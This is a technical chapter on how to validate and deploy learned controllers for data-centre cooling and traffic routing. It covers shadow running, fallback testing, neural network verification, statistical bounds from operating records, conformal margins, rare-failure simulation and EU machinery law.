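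Gradual change is the hardest to detect. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 °F a month looks normal from day to day, but after 20 months it is off by 2 °F. If engineers keep retraining the detector on recent data, it learns the drifted readings as normal. Comparing the sensor with a second one, as Luo and colleagues did with the sensors on the chiller and the shared pipe, can reveal the drift without machine learning.

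A detector of unfamiliar conditions may also flag harmless ones and miss incorrect readings that look familiar. It can therefore supplement a temperature trigger but not replace it.

### Shadow running and staged handover

In shadow running, the learned controller receives live readings and chooses commands, but the existing controller still runs the plant. This lets engineers find forbidden commands, late decisions, missing sensors and mistaken units without risk to the equipment.

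Shadow running doesn't show what the learned controller's commands would have done. If the learned controller keeps proposing warmer water while the existing controller keeps sending cold water, the records show only how the hall behaves with cold water. They won't show whether the warmer water would have overheated the hall after two hours.

The next stages therefore have to give the controller some influence. CISA advises testing on dedicated equipment first, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. Google's period of recommendations was a useful further step because it showed how the real plant responded while a person still checked each command. After that, an operator can limit the controller to a few machines, as Zhan and colleagues did, or to a narrow range of settings, as Google did.

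Each stage needs conditions for moving to the next, such as a month without an unexplained switch to the fallback. A retrained controller should at least repeat shadow running. If the controller is retrained daily, shadow running may last only a few hours, which is a reason to retrain less often once the plant is stable.

### Operators and fallbacks out of practice

*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that managers at Google could watch the system and see its confidence in its actions. This helps when that confidence is low, but it offers little protection against a faulty sensor, which can cause the system to choose a wrong action with high confidence.

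Many faults also develop faster than people can respond. If an operator takes ten minutes to notice a problem and act, the example hall warms by 4 °C. Human override is valuable for problems that develop over hours, or that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can't replace an automatic switch.

CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and may miss a danger that the AI has missed. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, including separate instruments and their own senses. Practice on the real plant is probably better still, since an operator can't learn from a written procedure how quickly the water responds to a valve.

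Fallback controllers deteriorate in a similar way. A valve that only the fallback uses may seize, or the fallback's rules may refer to a chiller that the plant has replaced, and nobody finds out until the fallback has to act. Suppose such faults occur on average once in ten years. With a monthly test, the fallback is out of order about 0.4% of the time, and with a yearly test about 5%. Without tests, the chance that it no longer works after five years is 39%.

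Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily, so they also saw every other day that the fallback worked. A plant that switches permanently to the learned controller loses this check. It could run on the fallback one day a month, with staff making some adjustments by hand. If the learned controller saves 13% of the energy, this would reduce the saving by only about 0.4 percentage points. Some of those days should be hot, because a fallback running fouled chillers may provide enough cooling in April but not in July.

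## Proof and testing of a trained controller

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so an engineer can sometimes prove that its output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. The plant is harder to describe exactly, because its sensors drift and its load depends on customers and the weather. A proof can cover the network alone or the network combined with a model of the plant, but engineers can only estimate how often the real plant will break a limit, using tests and operating records.

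### Bounding a network's output

Most verification tools use bound propagation. They start with the range of possible inputs and work out, layer by layer, what range each value inside the network can take. A network with two neurons is enough to show the main difficulty:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x is a server hall's heat load on a scale from 0 to 1, f is the extra cooling the controller commands, and the operator allows f to be at most 0.6.

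Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. The upper bound of 1 is above the limit of 0.6, so this doesn't prove that f stays within the limit. The true range is only 0 to 0.5, because f rises with x until x reaches 0.5 and then stays constant. The interval is too wide because its upper end combines the first term at x = 1 with the second term at x = 0.5 or less, although both terms always take the same x.

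A verifier can avoid this by splitting the range at 0.5 and keeping each term as an expression in x.

| Range of x | First term | Second term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, so 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | 0.5 |

This proves the limit. Splitting alone would not have been enough, since interval arithmetic on the upper half still gives 0 to 1.

Every neuron whose input can be positive or negative may need to be split into two cases, and 50 such neurons give about 10¹⁵ combinations. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how verifiers avoid trying them all. A verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose, drops each piece once the bounds prove the property there, and stops if it finds a counterexample. It can also bound a neuron's output between two straight lines and adjust their slopes. In the example, the second term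 stays between x − 0.5 and 0.5x, so f lies between 0.5x and 0.5, which gives the exact range without any split.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests these tools on shared problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the 13 tools compared in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems varied greatly in size.

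| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with altered pixels | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |
| Video streaming and database networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |

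The control problems are the smallest, partly because they require a broader proof. A safety certificate has to hold in every state the system might be in, whereas an image problem usually concerns small changes to one picture.

The streaming problems involve learned network controllers that choose a video's quality from measurements of the connection. One property to prove is that a larger input, such as more available bandwidth, never lowers the output. The proof would fail for a policy that reduces picture quality when the connection improves. However, the organisers adapted the benchmark's networks and properties to suit the verifiers, so a proof about an adapted network may not carry over to the original.

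Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 955 results from one tool, Agate, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's author attributes them mainly to a late bug. NeuralSAT had 94 such results and the winner had one. An operator who relies on a proof should therefore repeat it with a second, independent tool. Such tools are becoming easier to build. Two researchers made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems with no listed errors.

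Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the controller's processor rounds its results. Engineers can allow for the rounding error by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

The competition's new problem format can describe several networks at once. In principle, an engineer could use it to prove that a retrained controller's set-points always stay within 0.5 °C of the previous version's. This would help plants that retrain often, because engineers could use evidence about the old version to draw definite conclusions about the new one.

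### Searching for the worst traffic demands

A routing controller is often tested on how its plan compares with the best possible plan. Suppose a trained policy for the earlier triangle of 10 Gbit/s links between sites A, B and C always sends 75% of A's traffic for C directly and the rest through B. This works for the demands in the earlier example, but an engineer wants to find demands that the network could carry and this policy can't.

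The worst case is 20 Gbit/s from A to C with no other traffic. An even split would exactly fill both routes, but the policy puts 15 Gbit/s on the direct link, 50% more than it can carry. Random tests based on ordinary traffic would rarely include this case.

A search for weaknesses in a neural network policy can start from many sets of demands and repeatedly change each one in the direction that makes the policy perform worse relative to the optimum. Any weakness it finds is real, but proving that no worse one exists requires a verifier. If the design already guarantees link capacity, as gated reservation does, the search should look for demands where the policy delivers far less traffic than it could.

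*Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) reports a simpler test of a learned method called DOTE. The researchers picked the traffic demands that differed most from the average in DOTE's training data. On ordinary demands, DOTE loaded congested links about as heavily as the researchers' own method, which ignores past traffic, but it did worse on the unusual ones. Other demands could be more harmful, since the researchers selected these only for being unusual.

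A search for failures can also help engineers fix them. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) describes showing a language model some demands that a routing rule handles badly and some harmless ones, then asking it what the bad ones have in common. That work concerns hand-written rules, but the same comparison could suggest what to add to a learned policy's training data.

### Proving the network and plant together

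A routing plan can be checked in one pass, but a cooling controller's command changes the temperature it will see next. Take the earlier model of the server hall's next temperature,

T′ = T + 1.2 − 2u,

and suppose a trained controller sets the cooling level to u = 0.6 + 0.25(T − 26). Between 25 and 27 °C, its output always lies between 0.35 and 0.85. That is a property of the network alone, and it doesn't establish that the hall stays below 27 °C. If the cooling is weaker than expected and removes only 1.3u, the same controller lets the hall settle at 27.3 °C.

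To prove that the temperature limit holds, a verifier has to follow the controller and a model of the plant through time, which interval arithmetic does badly.

| Step | True range of temperatures | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 to 27 °C | 25 to 27 °C |
| 1 | 25.5 to 26.5 °C | 24.5 to 27.5 °C |
| 2 | 25.75 to 26.25 °C | 23.75 to 28.25 °C |

The true temperature range halves at every step, while the calculated range grows by half because it includes cases where a hot hall receives the weak cooling that the controller gives only to a cold one. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant's gives T′ = 13 + 0.5T, which produces the true range. Akinwande and colleagues built a verifier, CLIPPER, that can preserve links between values, such as the one between temperature and cooling, across many time steps.

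CLIPPER was tested on the 12 problems from the 2025 competition for closed-loop verification, which are described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The systems have 2 to 12 state variables and run for 10 to 50 steps. Four of the required properties were false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. The largest system in a successful proof had six state variables, and no tool could verify a drone with 12. The results apply to models that move in discrete steps, so they don't show what happens between steps.

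Engineers can also train a second network to describe an invariant set, then use a verifier to prove that the controller keeps the system inside it. This single proof covers any length of time, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the system step by step. The safety certificates in the 2026 competition are of this kind, and the systems they covered also had at most six state variables.

The server-room policy of Zhan and colleagues takes about 80 quantities as input. A proof for a system that size would also need a plant model with a guaranteed error bound, which is often harder to get than the network itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and trustworthy models of the environment among the open problems. For now, an operator will usually get more from a proof about a small filter or fallback controller than from an attempt to verify the whole learned system.

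### What a clean record shows

Without a proof, the operator has to rely on experience. If each hour independently has a chance p of a violation, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n hours without a violation, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

For the 2,000 hours without a violation in Zhan's trial, the upper bound is 0.0015 violations per hour, or about 13 a year. The true rate may well be far lower, but this record alone is too short to show it. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 hours without a violation, or three years. A single violation during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the test would have to last nearly five years.

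Protective functions must meet much stricter targets. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508 for a continuously operating function requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on one machine. A hundred identical machines could do it in about four months, but only if they all run the same version of the controller and face the full range of conditions.

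Real operating hours are not independent because violations cluster. If conditions last about a day, 2,000 hours amount to only 83 separate trials. The bound is still about 13 a year, but it now counts days with violations, each of which could include many hours above the limit.

A more serious weakness is that the record may include few or no hours of some conditions. If the 2,000 hours include 20 hours of heatwave, the bound for heatwave conditions is 3/20, or 15% per hour. If they include none, the record gives no bound for heatwaves. An operator should count hours separately for hot weather, high load and equipment faults. Retraining also restarts the count unless there is reason to apply the old version's record to the new one. If engineers retrain a controller daily, each version has at most 24 hours of its own, so its bound is at least 3/24, or 12.5% per hour.

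### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how much margin a prediction needs. An engineer collects 99 cases that the prediction model didn't train on, records the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

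If that error is 0.6 °C, a filter with a limit of 27 °C can reject any action with a predicted temperature above 26.4 °C. The method works for any prediction model and doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, so it suits neural networks. Two tools in the 2026 verification competition use it for networks too large for their exact methods, and their developers note that the method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

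The 95% is an average over all conditions. A margin that is always large enough in the 90% of hours that are cool, but only half the time in the 10% that are hot, still reaches 95% overall. The 95% also applies to each prediction separately, so at one prediction every five minutes, about 14 a day will have errors above the margin. More data allows a stricter level, but 99.9% requires at least 999 recorded errors.

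The assumption that the next case resembles the recorded ones also fails once a controller is in use. Errors recorded under the old controller may be a poor guide to errors at the warmer settings that a new one tends to choose. Choosing the cheapest action that passes favours actions whose temperatures the model underestimates, as in the screening of set-points. Sensor drift and fouling change the errors over time.

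Engineers can record errors while the learned controller runs and widen the margin after each large one. This can keep the long-run share of misses near 5%, but the margin widens only after a miss, so it isn't guaranteed to be large enough on the first day of a heatwave.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

An engineer can use a simulator to create dangerous conditions on purpose. Suppose a heatwave occurs on 1 day in 100 and a pump fails on 1 day in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on 1 day in 100,000, so almost all randomly simulated days would be harmless. The engineer can instead simulate 1,000 days with both. If the hall overheats on 200 of them, this combination causes overheating on 0.2/100,000 of all days, or 1 day in 500,000.

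The estimated risk depends on the assumed frequencies. If heat strains the pumps and makes a failure ten times as likely, the risk rises to once in 50,000 days. Any failure left out of the simulator adds nothing to the estimate.

When engineers don't know which combination of weather, load and fault timing is dangerous, they can use a program to search for it. The program varies all three and keeps the changes that bring the temperature closest to its limit. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, searches networks similarly. It spreads test inputs evenly over the permitted range, then refines the ones that produce the most extreme outputs.

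A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that a property holds. SobolBox sometimes reports that a property holds after such a search, and its developer acknowledges that this isn't a proof. The competition includes problems with counterexamples hidden so that standard searches tend to miss them. An engineer can test a search program in the same way, by planting a known fault in the simulator and checking whether the program finds it.

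Failures that a search finds are useful for retraining, but they can't then serve as the final test, because the retrained policy may have learned to handle only those cases. The engineer needs to run a new search on the retrained policy and replay the worst cases on the real equipment where this is safe.

### What EU machinery law asks for

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers equipment with powered moving parts, such as robot arms, but not routing or chip-layout software.

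The strictest rules concern safety functions, which are protective functions whose failure could increase a risk. A learned detector that stops an arm when a person approaches performs a safety function. A policy that only chooses efficient set-points generally doesn't, if separate equipment provides the protection. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess a product if its machine-learning components have "self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before sale.

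Several of the requirements determine what evidence a manufacturer must produce or keep.

| Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment that covers foreseeable changes in behaviour | Self-evolving machines |
| No actions outside a defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines |
| Records of safety-related decisions, kept for one year | Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines |
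| A log of safety-software versions, kept for five years | All control systems |
| No changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during learning | All control systems |

"Defined task and movement space" is legal wording for an operating envelope, and a safety filter is a natural way to enforce it. None of these requirements sets a maximum violation rate or specifies a test method.

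The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the machinery rules. The European Commission must write the detailed rules in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The law also says that AI intended only to optimise performance does not perform a safety function under the AI Act.

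Until the new rules arrive, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-safety body, stresses that the existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards can't create protections missing from the law. The objection has some force because the general requirements forbid hazardous behaviour but don't specify how much testing is enough to rule it out.

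International standards don't yet settle what evidence a learned safety component needs. The 2024 technical report from ISO/IEC describes methods for using AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. A successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first, on requirements, in May 2024. The second will give guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer who plans to sell a learned safety component in 2027 should therefore agree with the assessor early on which proofs, test hours and simulated failures will count.
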